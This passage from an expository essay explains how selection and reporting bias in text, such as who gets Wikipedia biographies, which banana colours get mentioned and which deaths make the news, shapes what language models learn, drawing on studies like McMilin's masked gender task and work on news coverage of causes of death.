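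This agrees with a study of sociologists by Adams and colleagues, whom XOR'easter and Bayer quote. The study tentatively concluded that women's pages were no more likely to be deleted, and that "women are less likely to appear in the first place". Most of the selection happens before deletion is considered, when someone decides whether to cover a person or to start an article.

Merging has a clearer effect on how women appear in the record. When editors merged or redirected a woman's biography, they sent it to a man's biography about 20% of the time, whereas they sent a man's biography to a woman's less than 2% of the time. The women whose biographies were merged into a man's no longer have their own entry and appear in his instead.

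Other evidence about deletion is harder to use. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023) studied 843 academics whose biographies editors had nominated for deletion. Among white men, those with more press coverage were more likely to keep their entries, but the study found no significant difference for women or people of color. XOR'easter and Bayer object that editors don't judge academics by how often newspapers mention them. They add that the sample included only 69 women of color, and that the gap in coverage between kept and deleted biographies was larger among them than among white men. With so few women of color in the sample, that gap may be real even though it wasn't statistically significant.

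### The masked gender task

McMilin ran what appear to be the first direct tests of whether language models learn such associations from selected text. Her first paper of 2022 assumes this diagram:

date or place → access to resources ← gender

Access in turn affects S, entry into the dataset. For Wikipedia, the idea is that people need resources to become well known enough for an entry, and that women's access to them has varied by period and country. McMilin applies the same diagram to Reddit, a site of discussion forums. How moderators and members run a forum there may discourage women from taking part, even if its topic is unrelated to gender.

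Access is a collider in the diagram, but that doesn't determine the direction of the correlation. McMilin's prediction that later dates will go with female pronouns also depends on the assumption that access has become more equal over time.

McMilin tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in words hidden from a passage. Her masked gender task uses sentences that don't reveal the person's sex, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", and records the probability of each likely word for the blank. She used only stages of life up to adulthood, because in many places there are more elderly women than elderly men. She varied the tense, the wording and the year, from 1801 to 2011. For each sentence, she added up the probabilities of male words and of female words among the model's five most likely guesses, then averaged these totals over the 36 sentences for each year.

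For place, she used the ten lowest-ranked and ten highest-ranked countries in the World Economic Forum's 2021 index of gender equality. For Reddit, she ordered large forums by the share of commenters who said they were women. The table gives the slope, in percentage points per step along each list, and the correlation coefficient r. An r of 1 or −1 means the averages lie exactly on a straight line.

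| List | Model | Female words: slope | Female words: r | Male words: slope | Male words: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | BERT large | 0.235 | 0.83 | −0.016 | −0.12 |
| Dates | RoBERTa large | 0.149 | 0.76 | −0.055 | −0.29 |
| Countries | BERT large | 0.381 | 0.48 | −0.589 | −0.70 |
| Countries | RoBERTa large | 0.277 | 0.72 | −0.247 | −0.53 |
| Forums | BERT large | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
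| Forums | RoBERTa large | 0.071 | 0.34 | −0.074 | −0.30 |

Both models gave female words more probability for later dates, with correlations above 0.75. These high correlations show that the rise was steady but don't measure its size. McMilin further trained a smaller BERT on about 105,000 Wikipedia biographies and had it choose only between male and female. Its slope for dates was 0.558, more than twice that of the unmodified BERT.

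Male words hardly declined in the unmodified BERT. If the model had learned only that women replace men over time, male words should have fallen about as much as female words rose. McMilin notes that for dates after 2000, both models became more likely to choose a gendered pronoun of either sex. Some of the rise in female words may therefore be unrelated to the balance between women and men.

The comparison of forums is the most informative part of the paper, because the two models had different training data. RoBERTa learned from BERT's sources and others, including web pages that Reddit users had linked to. So only RoBERTa should have picked up the forums' imbalance, and it was the only one to show a noticeable correlation. If the ordinary meanings of the forums' names explained this result, BERT should have shown it as well, since many of the names are not neutral and the list runs from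 "nfl" near one end to "relationships" at the other.

This evidence is thin. RoBERTa's additional data did not explicitly include Reddit's discussions, and McMilin only supposes that forum names appeared in a relevant context in the linked pages. The two models also differ in other ways, and RoBERTa may simply have learned more about what the names refer to. McMilin calls for more robust testing.

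### When a sentence settles the question

McMilin's second paper of 2022 illustrates the idea with a guessing game. Someone guessing the sex of a random person born in 1801 has about even odds of being right, but someone who knows that the person comes from a random Wikipedia page should guess a man. A model trained only on selected text may guess a man even when the person is chosen at random from everyone born that year.

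The paper extended the task to 60 sentences for each date or country and compared base and large versions of both models. The association with gender showed no obvious trend with model size. This is unsurprising if the association is in the training text, because a larger model should learn it too.

McMilin also put dates in front of sentences from Winogender, a set of tests in which a pronoun could refer to one of two people. In one, a doctor tells a man that "he" or "she" would be on vacation next week. The pronoun refers to the doctor, whose sex is unknown. Moving from early dates to late ones changed RoBERTa large's probability of a female pronoun by 14 percentage points. In another, the doctor tells the man that he would be at risk without a vaccination. Here the pronoun refers to the man, and the date changed the probability by only 0.1 points. The date had a large effect only when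 the sentence didn't indicate the person's sex, which suggests that tests can miss a learned association when the text supplies the answer.

### Other explanations for the result

McMilin did not measure access to resources in the datasets or the models. She drew the diagram from intuition and knowledge of the subject, then found the correlations it led her to expect. Those correlations support the diagram only to the extent that other explanations would predict something different.

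English writers long used "he" for a person whose sex they did not know, a habit that faded in the late 20th century. A model trained on old books could learn to associate early dates with "he" even if the books covered women and men equally. This explanation is weaker for BERT, because most of its training text came from Wikipedia, which began in 2001. The date in a test sentence is the date of the event, not of the writing, and recent articles about the 1850s mostly use "he" for particular men. The smaller BERT that McMilin trained on biographies showed a correlation of 0.93 between date and female words. Pronouns in biographies usually refer to real people, so the choice of subjects is enough to produce a strong trend.

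A writer's selection is harder to separate from the unequal lives that women and men led. Sentences that give both a person and a year often describe public events, such as elections and battles, in which women had little or no part. BERT may have learned who held public roles in 1850, rather than who was left out of the encyclopedia. Either would make the model wrong about the sex of a random teenager in 1850, but only the second is a fault in how editors chose their subjects. Without a measure of access, McMilin's test cannot show how much of the trend comes from each.

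Her coefficients also depend on the order of the items, because she calculated them from each item's position in the list. This matters little for evenly spaced years, but the list of countries jumps from the ten least equal to the ten most equal, so its correlation mostly compares those two groups. Countries aren't perfectly neutral either; Saudi Arabia, for example, is on the list and has many more men than women because of migrant labor.

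McMilin's results are good evidence that BERT and RoBERTa associated date with gender. Selection is a plausible source of much of that association, but the results don't establish how much. She cites a proof that, if her diagram is correct, the true probabilities cannot be recovered from the selected text alone.

### Later models

*Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022, later updated) repeated the date and country tests on more models, the newest of which was GPT-4 Turbo Preview as of February 2024. Model size again had little effect on the correlations, even though the known sizes differed by a factor of about 1,000. Post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, seemed to matter more.

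The prompts for the GPT models had to request the missing "gendered pronoun", so the results show which sex their answers favored when neutral ones were discouraged. In the Winogender sentences, the date also affected some GPT models less than it affected RoBERTa. Among sentences that left the person's sex open, changing the date moved the answer by more than half a percentage point in 79% of cases for RoBERTa large, 47% for GPT-4 Turbo Preview and 24% for GPT-4. McMilin suggests that the GPT models' training data may have included the Winogender sentences, which would make the smaller effect hard to interpret.

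Nobody appears to have repeated the masked gender task on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still associate early dates with men when a sentence gives no other clue.

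## What does a predictor learn from the fact that something was mentioned?

Reporting bias is the gap between how often people mention something and how often it occurs. It affects both whom editors choose as the subject of a biography and which details the biographer includes. Biographers leave out nearly everything about a person. For example, they don't record that their subject had two legs, but if she had only one, they would usually mention it.

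### Why writers leave out the obvious

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. A speaker who follows it skips anything the listener already knows or can work out. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, add that people also try to be interesting. For example, reports of a forest fire list the homes it destroyed but rarely the chipmunks it killed. Being rare isn't enough to get something reported, since a scratch on the left arm may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone writes about it.

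People tend to state an attribute when it is unusual and leave it out when it is expected. Linguists describe this in terms of markedness. An unmarked expression, such as "banana", is the default, and a marked one, such as "green banana", adds something that sets the case apart.

*When redundancy is useful* (2019) models a speaker who weighs how much a color word would help a listener when the scene has only one banana. In an illustration with assumed values, the bare word "banana" fits a yellow banana at 0.9, a brown one at 0.35 and a blue one at 0.1. Adding the right color raises the fit to 0.99 in each case, so it helps little for yellow and a lot for blue. The simulated speaker names the color 5% of the time for the yellow banana, 71% for the brown one and 96% for the blue one. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) reports that real speakers in the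 related experiment never called a lone yellow banana "the yellow banana", but almost always called a lone blue one "the blue banana".

### What a stated color is evidence of

Suppose that 95% of bananas are yellow and the rest are green, and that writers state the color of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. Out of 100,000 bananas in text, they state the color of 950 yellow bananas and 2,000 green ones. About 68% of the stated colors are green, though only 5% of the bananas are. When a writer doesn't state the color, the banana is yellow 97% of the time.

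Writers also mention a color because it matters to the passage, as it might in a recipe. Suppose the color matters for 10% of bananas, whatever color they are. The invented rates below agree with the overall rates of 1% and 40%.

| | Bananas | Chance that the writer states the color | Stated colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, color doesn't matter | 85,500 | 0.2% | 171 |
| Yellow, color matters | 9,500 | 8.2% | 779 |
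| Green, color doesn't matter | 4,500 | 35% | 1,575 |
| Green, color matters | 500 | 85% | 425 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 2,950 |

A banana's color matters in 41% of the passages that state it, compared with 10% of all passages, so a mention is evidence that the color is relevant. It is also evidence that the color is unusual. Mention is a collider, so among passages that state the color, learning that one of these is true makes the other less likely. If the stated color is yellow, it matters to the passage 82% of the time, but if it is green, only 21% of the time. The selection odds ratio between being green and being relevant is 0.06. Someone who read only the stated colors would conclude that recipes call for yellow bananas and that green bananas usually appear where color doesn't matter.

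### Counting colors in text

Gordon and Van Durme wrote for researchers who built databases of general knowledge by extracting statements from text, often assuming that frequent statements were more likely to be true. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time", and "murdered" about four times as often as "breathed". One extraction program had found nearly a million passages implying that people can have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 implying that they can have spleens. Such counts can also exaggerate how common a rare feature is without making it look more common than the usual one. Brown hair appeared only about one and a half times as often as red hair.

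In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models pick up this bias. They asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colors, and compared the answers with text and with models of the time. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". As Grice's maxim predicts, a color word came directly before the object's name less often for objects with one typical color, such as carrots (5.6% of cases), than for objects that can be any color, such as shirts (20.3%).

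For the 198 objects with one typical color, the color that appeared most often with the object's name in the books was correct only 44% of the time. The best text-only model, RoBERTa, scored 43%. This is far better than guessing among 11 colors, so the text carries information about the world, but the model was no better than simple counts. Models also trained on images were less affected by the bias, but still showed some of it.

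The result changed with model size. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave larger models the unfinished sentence "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of the 11 possible endings. In some tests, the prompt began with five solved examples. The table shows accuracy for objects with one typical color. The GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates.

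| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 40% | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71% | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 35% | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44% | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53% | 81% |

The largest models' few mistakes were often defensible. Of ten errors by the largest PaLM, Liu and colleagues judged only one, a red picnic basket, to be clearly wrong. Across all 521 objects, the smallest PaLM's answers correlated more strongly with the counts from books (0.62) than with human judgments (0.53). The largest PaLM's answers correlated more strongly with human judgments (0.66) than with the counts (0.60).

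### Why a correct answer can coexist with skewed text

A model that answers "yellow" when asked what color bananas are may still write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" in a story, because the two tasks call for different conditional probabilities. Text that follows a question about the usual color of bananas normally gives that color. In a story, a writer who puts a color before "banana" has probably chosen an unusual one. A predictor that learned both patterns would be right about both kinds of text.

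Liu and colleagues suggest that the word "most" in their prompt may have helped. Writers use "most" to describe what is typical, so a model that has learned this usage could avoid the colors that people mention because they are odd. The counts from books covered only a color word and the object directly after it, so they would miss a longer passage that explained the usual color.

Writers also reveal what is normal without stating it. Gordon and Van Durme point to presuppositions, such as the one in "Both my legs hurt" that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the writer expected it to break, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. Similarly, a sentence about bananas that are "still green" implies that they will change color. A large model could combine many such clues to learn that bananas are usually yellow, even if the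 phrase "yellow banana" is rare.

A model that can correctly report the usual color of bananas may still mention each color as often as human writers do. If a model matched the invented rates above and wrote stories containing 10,000 bananas, it would state the color of about 295 of them, and 200 of those would be green. A reader who assumed that the rest were mostly yellow would be right. A developer who estimated how common green bananas are from the stated colors alone would greatly overestimate it, even though the same model could have answered correctly if asked directly.

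### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Events are a harder test than colors because whether an event is typical depends on who does what to whom. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used 1,215 pairs of sentences, one more plausible than the other. A model passed if it assigned the more plausible sentence a higher probability. The five main models in the study's later revision ranged from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023).

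In the main set, some pairs contrasted a possible event with one that was usually impossible, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. The models got 93% to 98% of these right, and people got all of them right. Other pairs contrasted a likely event with an unlikely one, such as a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. The models got 74% to 84% of these right, and people got 95%. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even MPT fell short of people.

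Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation. People write about unlikely events because they are unlikely, but they almost never write about impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. A model trained on such text would see unlikely events more often than they happen and hardly any impossible ones.

However, the experiment does not rule out other explanations. Impossible sentences usually broke a rule about which nouns can go with a verb, and such rules are easy to learn from text. People also rated the two versions more similarly in the unlikely pairs, with an average difference of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the impossible pairs. A cleaner test would compare equally unlikely events that people write about at different rates.

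### Newer text models

*Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests whether models adjust when the context calls for something unusual. In one example, Mary is described as either boring or surprising, then digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. In earlier reading experiments, when Mary was surprising, people tended to find the fork easier to process than the shovel by the end of the sentence.

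In nine Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, describing Mary as surprising made "fork" more probable, but "shovel" remained more probable on average. Larger models did better only in some contexts. When the person was described as surprising, the gap between the usual and unusual word was about 3 standardized units in the instruction-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 1.3 in the one with 70 billion. When the text instead said that Mary was describing a dream, the larger model did no better.

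This result is compatible with a model that has learned to give unusual answers more probability overall. People can dig with many unusual things. If a model put 40% on "shovel" and 2% on each of thirty unusual tools, those tools would total 60%, but "shovel" would still be the most likely single word. Bananas have few plausible colors, so one unusual color can more easily overtake the usual one. When Liu, Oh and Demberg had models complete the sentences, the answers became more varied in the surprising contexts, though less so than people's answers.

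They also asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to reason about how expected each word was and score it out of 100. The models now rated the fork above the shovel when Mary was surprising. This reversal did not appear when the only cue was that the text was a conversation, where people normally expect others to say something worth hearing. Explicit reasoning can therefore reveal knowledge of what people mention that next-word rankings do not show, but mostly when the text makes the cue obvious.

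A mention can also change what a reader believes is usual for a person. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) uses the example "Mary went to a restaurant. She ate there!" Readers would already assume that Mary ate, so the remark suggests that she usually doesn't eat at restaurants. People vary in how readily they draw this conclusion.

In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied what is inferred from the fact that something was mentioned, using about 900 people and 28 combinations of model and test method. In one dialogue, a speaker reports that Anahita thanked her boss and adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" People inferred that Anahita's thanks are usually less sincere. Without "And hey, guess what," they tended to infer that she usually means it. In earlier experiments, people inferred that the mentioned behavior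 was unusual even without this phrase, possibly because the longer background stories described what was typical. When the event was already unusual, such as Anahita being in tears, hearing about it made people think it was more usual for her.

Only 6 of the 28 combinations showed both kinds of inference, and 4 of those were larger models that reasoned step by step. Framing also affected the answers. When Chi and colleagues moved a question about an event into a dialogue that did not mention the event, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning kept the same rating more than 80% of the time for both usual and unusual events. So some of the failures may come from unstable judgments about what is typical, rather than from not having learned why people mention things.

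### What captions leave out

People who caption photographs also omit what they consider obvious or unimportant. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied LAION, a collection of about two billion web images with captions. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions usefully described where objects were relative to each other, 0.1% indicated what was absent, 0.2% placed the scene before or after some event, and 1.7% gave a count.

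Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images to captions, with different sizes and amounts of training. Scaling up did not improve the models' judgments of position or of the order of events. It improved counting, but they estimate that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing. On captions containing "not", the models scored below chance because they tended to ignore the word. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help overall, which suggests that speakers of many languages leave out the same things.

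Changing the instructions to human writers affected the captions much more. In a controlled study, people described the same 100 photographs under one of four sets of instructions. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Count | Absence | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, an older caption dataset | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
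| LLaVA-1.5, which asks for counts and positions | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo, which also asks for counts and positions | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| New instructions asking for all four | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

The writers could see all this information but left most of it out until someone asked for it. Training a model on more of it helps at least a little. One model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4% after further training on data in which 39% of examples involved counting, but only to 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Text written by a model doesn't avoid the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text under instructions to include counts and positions, but many of those it gave were wrong.

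The paper's title overstates its evidence. The scaling tests cover only one family of models, trained on web captions. Other models in the study did far better. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, scored 98% on position, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97% on before and after but only 65% on absence. Their developers haven't published the training data, so it is unclear whether better captions made the difference. The test left out color because it is easy for models that train on images. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look different.

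### "Female surgeon"

Markedness also applies to people. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two image generators, cites research in which listeners took generic masculine words to mean men, even after being told to read them as neutral. It also describes scholarship on whiteness as an unmarked norm that makes other identities stand out. If writers say "female surgeon" for women and just "surgeon" for men, a predictor can learn that "female" is more likely than "male" before "surgeon", and that "he" is more likely than "she" after "surgeon" alone.

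Rarity does not fully explain which jobs attract such labels. Ju, Ulrich and Williams compared US employment figures for 37 occupations with about 119 billion words from Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia. The correlation between how strongly one sex dominated a job and how often writers stated gender was close to zero, at 0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia. It would have been clearly positive if writers treated gender like banana color and mentioned it mostly when it was surprising. On Reddit, writers stated gender more often in occupations with more women, with a correlation of about 0.5. This held for both "male" and "female".

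One possible reason is that people treat men as the default and think of gender mainly in connection with women, so jobs like nursing bring it to mind. Many of the Reddit comments about female-dominated jobs were also sexual or insulting, which has little to do with surprise. Ju and colleagues couldn't tell a worker's sex when the writer left it out, so they had to assume that the workers people discuss match the US workforce. They also had Llama 2 rewrite Wikipedia's articles, and the link with female-dominated jobs was weak in the originals and weaker in the rewrites.

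Models fill in unstated attributes with defaults. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, for love stories about a nurse. If the opening did not give the nurse's sex, the stories were typically about a woman in a relationship with a man. Most nurses are women, so making the nurse a woman by default matches the majority. But the model sometimes did so even when it contradicted the opening, which referred to "his partner".

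Stating a person's group in a prompt can change much more of a model's description than that one attribute. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) examined how models describe themselves when playing people from different groups. Words such as "heritage" and "culture" distinguished the descriptions of non-White people, and "resilience" distinguished those of Black people. Such words were less common in all the models tested when the prompt used names to indicate the group or was phrased as an interview. This would be expected if the models had learned when writers mention race. Writers often state someone's race because the passage is about race, so an explicit label in a prompt makes that kind of passage more likely.

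## How does news coverage distort what seems common and what seems connected?

An editor with room for one death will usually pick a murder over a heart attack, so anyone who counts deaths in the news will overestimate how common murder is relative to heart attacks. The same choices can make unrelated features of events seem connected.

### What Americans die from and what they read about

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares what Americans died from in 2023 with that year's articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It covers the 12 most common causes of death plus drug overdose, homicide and terrorism. These 15 causes accounted for 76% of deaths in the country.

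*Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025), a methods document, explains how the team counted articles. They searched Media Cloud, a database of online news, for terms such as "heart attack" and "cardiac arrest", and kept an article only if relevant terms appeared more than once. This removed most passing mentions, such as when an obituary names the cause of death without discussing it.

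Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths studied but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times its share. The three outlets differ in their politics but divided their coverage similarly. When Acisu repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources, cancer's share of coverage was somewhat larger and terrorism's slightly smaller, but the overall pattern was the same.

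The terrorism figure needs care because terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, but the searches also counted articles about terrorism abroad, and Hamas attacked Israel that year. Even if nine in ten of the articles were about other countries, terrorism's share of coverage without them would still be about 2,000 times its share of deaths. The homicide searches were also broad. They included words like "assault" and "shooting", so they picked up attacks that killed nobody.

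An earlier study by Calvin Isch covered 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, report that he found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. Per death, terrorism got about 11,600 times as much coverage as heart disease. The 2023 figures for the New York Times imply a ratio of about 190,000. Much of the difference between the two ratios probably comes from the attacks of September 2001, which added nearly 3,000 deaths to Isch's total. Homicide is a steadier example, because a ratio of articles to deaths can be enormous just because few people died. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* puts homicide's coverage per death in Isch's data at about 100 times that of heart disease.

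Our World in Data's main explanation is that news has to be new. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about those deaths would never change. Readers also prefer stories about particular people, and publishers need readers.

### Do people make the same mistake?

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) surveyed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon. They presented 106 pairs of causes of death, drawn from a list of 41, and asked which cause in each pair was more common. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

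In another experiment, students estimated how many people die from each cause each year. The table shows some answers from a group of 39 who had been told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The third column gives the estimate expected for any cause that kills as many people, based on a curve fitted to all the answers. The last column gives the number of deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975.

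| Cause | Official deaths per year | Estimate expected from the curve | Students' estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 380 | 688 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 1,200 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 4,000 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 4,700 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 6,300 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 20,000 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 53,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

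The students generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Their estimates for particular causes also departed from this general pattern, and news coverage might help explain those departures. Their figure for tornadoes was nearly eight times too high, but the general pattern accounts for a factor of about four, leaving a factor of only 1.8 specific to tornadoes.

In the 1978 data, students estimated less than half the true number of homicides, and they overestimated homicide only relative to causes of death that were about as common. People often miss this distinction. For example, *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for cognitive biases in language models, cites risk-perception research as showing that people overestimate homicides relative to the statistics.

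Across the causes, the departures of the students' estimates from the curve had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of deaths reported in the newspaper, and 0.56 in a second group of students. That fits the idea that news shapes beliefs, but the students' estimates were much closer to the truth than to the newspaper's coverage. The newspaper reported 9.6 homicides for every suicide, while the students' estimates imply a ratio of about 1.3 and the true ratio was 0.77. Either the students got most of their information elsewhere or they made a large allowance for what newspapers tend to print.

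Lichtenstein and colleagues warned 30 students that publicity and vividness distort judgments of how common events are, and asked them to resist the effect. The warned students' answers were no more accurate than those of students who received no warning.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who both worked on the 1978 study, published a study of newspapers in 1979. *Charting Death* quotes their finding that the newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long. In the quoted passage, diseases kill almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide does, which looks like an error because the death rates in the 1978 paper give a ratio of about 92.

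Later researchers have confirmed that news coverage is skewed, but they disagree about its effect on people. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four possible explanations of how people judge which risk is more common. Two did about equally well: that people recall cases among those they know, and that they have a rough sense of how often things happen but pull their estimates towards the average. The second would produce the general curve even if newspapers had no influence. *How do people judge risks* also found that personal experience fitted people's answers best, while encounters in the media "played a negligible role". Pachur, in *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*, directly challenges the 1978 conclusion that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones.

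Surveys can make the media's influence look clearer than it is. Our World in Data cites one in which 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. But people who live near a lot of crime have reason both to worry and to follow the news, so local crime rates could be confounding the comparison.

Nobody appears to have given the 1978 questions to a language model and compared its errors with news coverage. *CogBias* includes tests on vivid and easily recalled events, but does not appear to repeat the judgments about causes of death. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) puts a recent example of an outcome in the prompt and checks whether the model then rates that outcome as more likely. This measures the effect of the prompt and provides little evidence about the effect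 of training on thousands of murder reports.

A direct test would also have to account for mortality tables, which are widely available online. A model could give the official figure for diabetes deaths and still have too many characters in its stories die by murder, just as it can give the usual color of bananas correctly and still write mostly about green ones.

### How coverage links a cause of death to fame

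Like wealth and scandal in the earlier example, fame and murder can each get a person into the news. This creates a false link between fame and cause of death in news coverage.

Suppose that heart disease kills 30,000 people and murder kills 1,000, and that one in a thousand of each group is famous. Newspapers report every famous death, half of the other murders and 0.1% of the other deaths from heart disease. They then report about 60 deaths from heart disease, half of them of famous people, and about 500 murders, only one of them of a famous person. A reader could easily conclude that fame raises the risk of heart disease, even though famous people make up the same share of both groups.

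### Why faraway disasters look deadlier

Distance can have a similar effect. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites Eisensee and Strömberg's study of American television news from 1968 to 2002. They found that a disaster in Africa needed about 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equivalent coverage.

To see how this could affect an association, suppose that disasters are equally deadly everywhere. Each kills at least 10 people, and the share that kill more than d people is 10/d. So 10% kill more than 100, 1% kill more than 1,000, and the median death toll is 20. Suppose also that newspapers cover nearby disasters with more than 50 deaths and faraway ones with more than 2,000.

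If the threshold is T, the share of disasters that get coverage is 10/T. Among those, the share with more than d deaths is

(10/d) / (10/T) = T/d

This equals one half when d = 2T, so the median covered disaster has twice as many deaths as the threshold.

| | Nearby | Far away |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Median deaths in all disasters | 20 | 20 |
| Threshold for coverage | 50 | 2,000 |
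| Disasters covered | 2,000 | 50 |
| Median deaths in covered disasters | 100 | 4,000 |
| Covered disasters with more than 4,000 deaths | 25 (1.25%) | 25 (50%) |

News coverage makes faraway disasters seem 40 times rarer than nearby ones and 40 times deadlier, although neither is true in the world. The selection odds ratio between being far away and killing more than 4,000 people is 79.

The 40-fold gap between the medians would be the same if the share of disasters above d deaths were (10/d)^a, for any positive a. With a coverage threshold of T deaths, the median covered disaster would have T × 2^(1/a) deaths, so the ratio of the two medians would still equal the ratio of the two thresholds.

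The link between distance and deaths among covered disasters depends on the threshold for coverage being sharp. Suppose instead that every tenfold rise in deaths doubles the chance of coverage, from 5% at 10 deaths to 40% at 10,000, and that being far away divides that chance by three. A faraway disaster would still need about 40 times as many deaths as a nearby one to have the same chance of coverage. But the effects of distance and deaths would multiply, so covered disasters would be about equally deadly in both places. Eisensee and Strömberg's result therefore shows that coverage is unequal, but not how strongly it links distance with deaths, which depends on how steeply coverage rises as deaths increase.

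Cai and colleagues looked for the same inequality in newer data. They searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French for reports of 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. In American news, a disaster in Nigeria needed 10 times as many deaths as one in Russia to get the same attention, and a terrorist attack there needed 21 times as many. A country's GDP predicted coverage of its disasters, while being in Africa rather than Europe made no clear difference. The death toll needed for coverage may therefore depend more on wealth than on distance, in which case the news would make disasters in poor countries look deadlier than they are.

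These multipliers are rough because the data cover only half a year and Cai and colleagues filled in missing death tolls with the average. They also tested an adapted version of Eisensee and Strömberg's keyword method for finding reports, and for some events, most of the articles it found were about something else.

Disasters can also get attention for reasons other than deaths. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person and appeared in 2,617 articles, almost as many as Cyclone Amphan in India, which killed 90. If eruptions get covered even when almost nobody dies, covered eruptions will tend to look less deadly than covered storms.

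### Why do models give free countries low marks for press freedom?

Governments also affect what gets written down. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, compared six models' ratings of press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index, in which experts rate 180 countries. They asked each model the 117 questions from the index's survey, adding a country's name to each, and converted the multiple-choice answers into a score from 0 (least free) to 100.

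All six models rated most countries as less free than the experts did. The abstract gives the share of countries each model underrated as 71% to 93%, but the results for each model go up to 97%. The gap was also larger for freer countries. Loaiza and colleagues fitted a line to each model's gap, and the last two columns of the table show the ratings those lines imply for a country with little press freedom and one with a lot.

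| Model | Countries rated below the index | Change in the gap per index point | Implied rating where the index is 20 | Implied rating where the index is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 97% | −0.19 | 10 | 67 |
| Gemini | 96% | −0.33 | 15 | 62 |
| Qwen | 93% | −0.36 | 17 | 62 |
| Falcon | 89% | −0.67 | 28 | 50 |
| Mistral | 87% | −0.32 | 20 | 67 |
| DeepSeek | 71% | −0.18 | 21 | 79 |

Loaiza and colleagues believe that differences in reporting are part of the explanation. Journalists in free countries can document attacks on the press, whereas authoritarian governments suppress such reports. For example, if one country has 10 violations and its newspapers report 9, while another has 100 and its newspapers report 5, a reader who counts reports will think the first country is worse. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They did not examine any training data or measure how much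 critical reporting each country produces.

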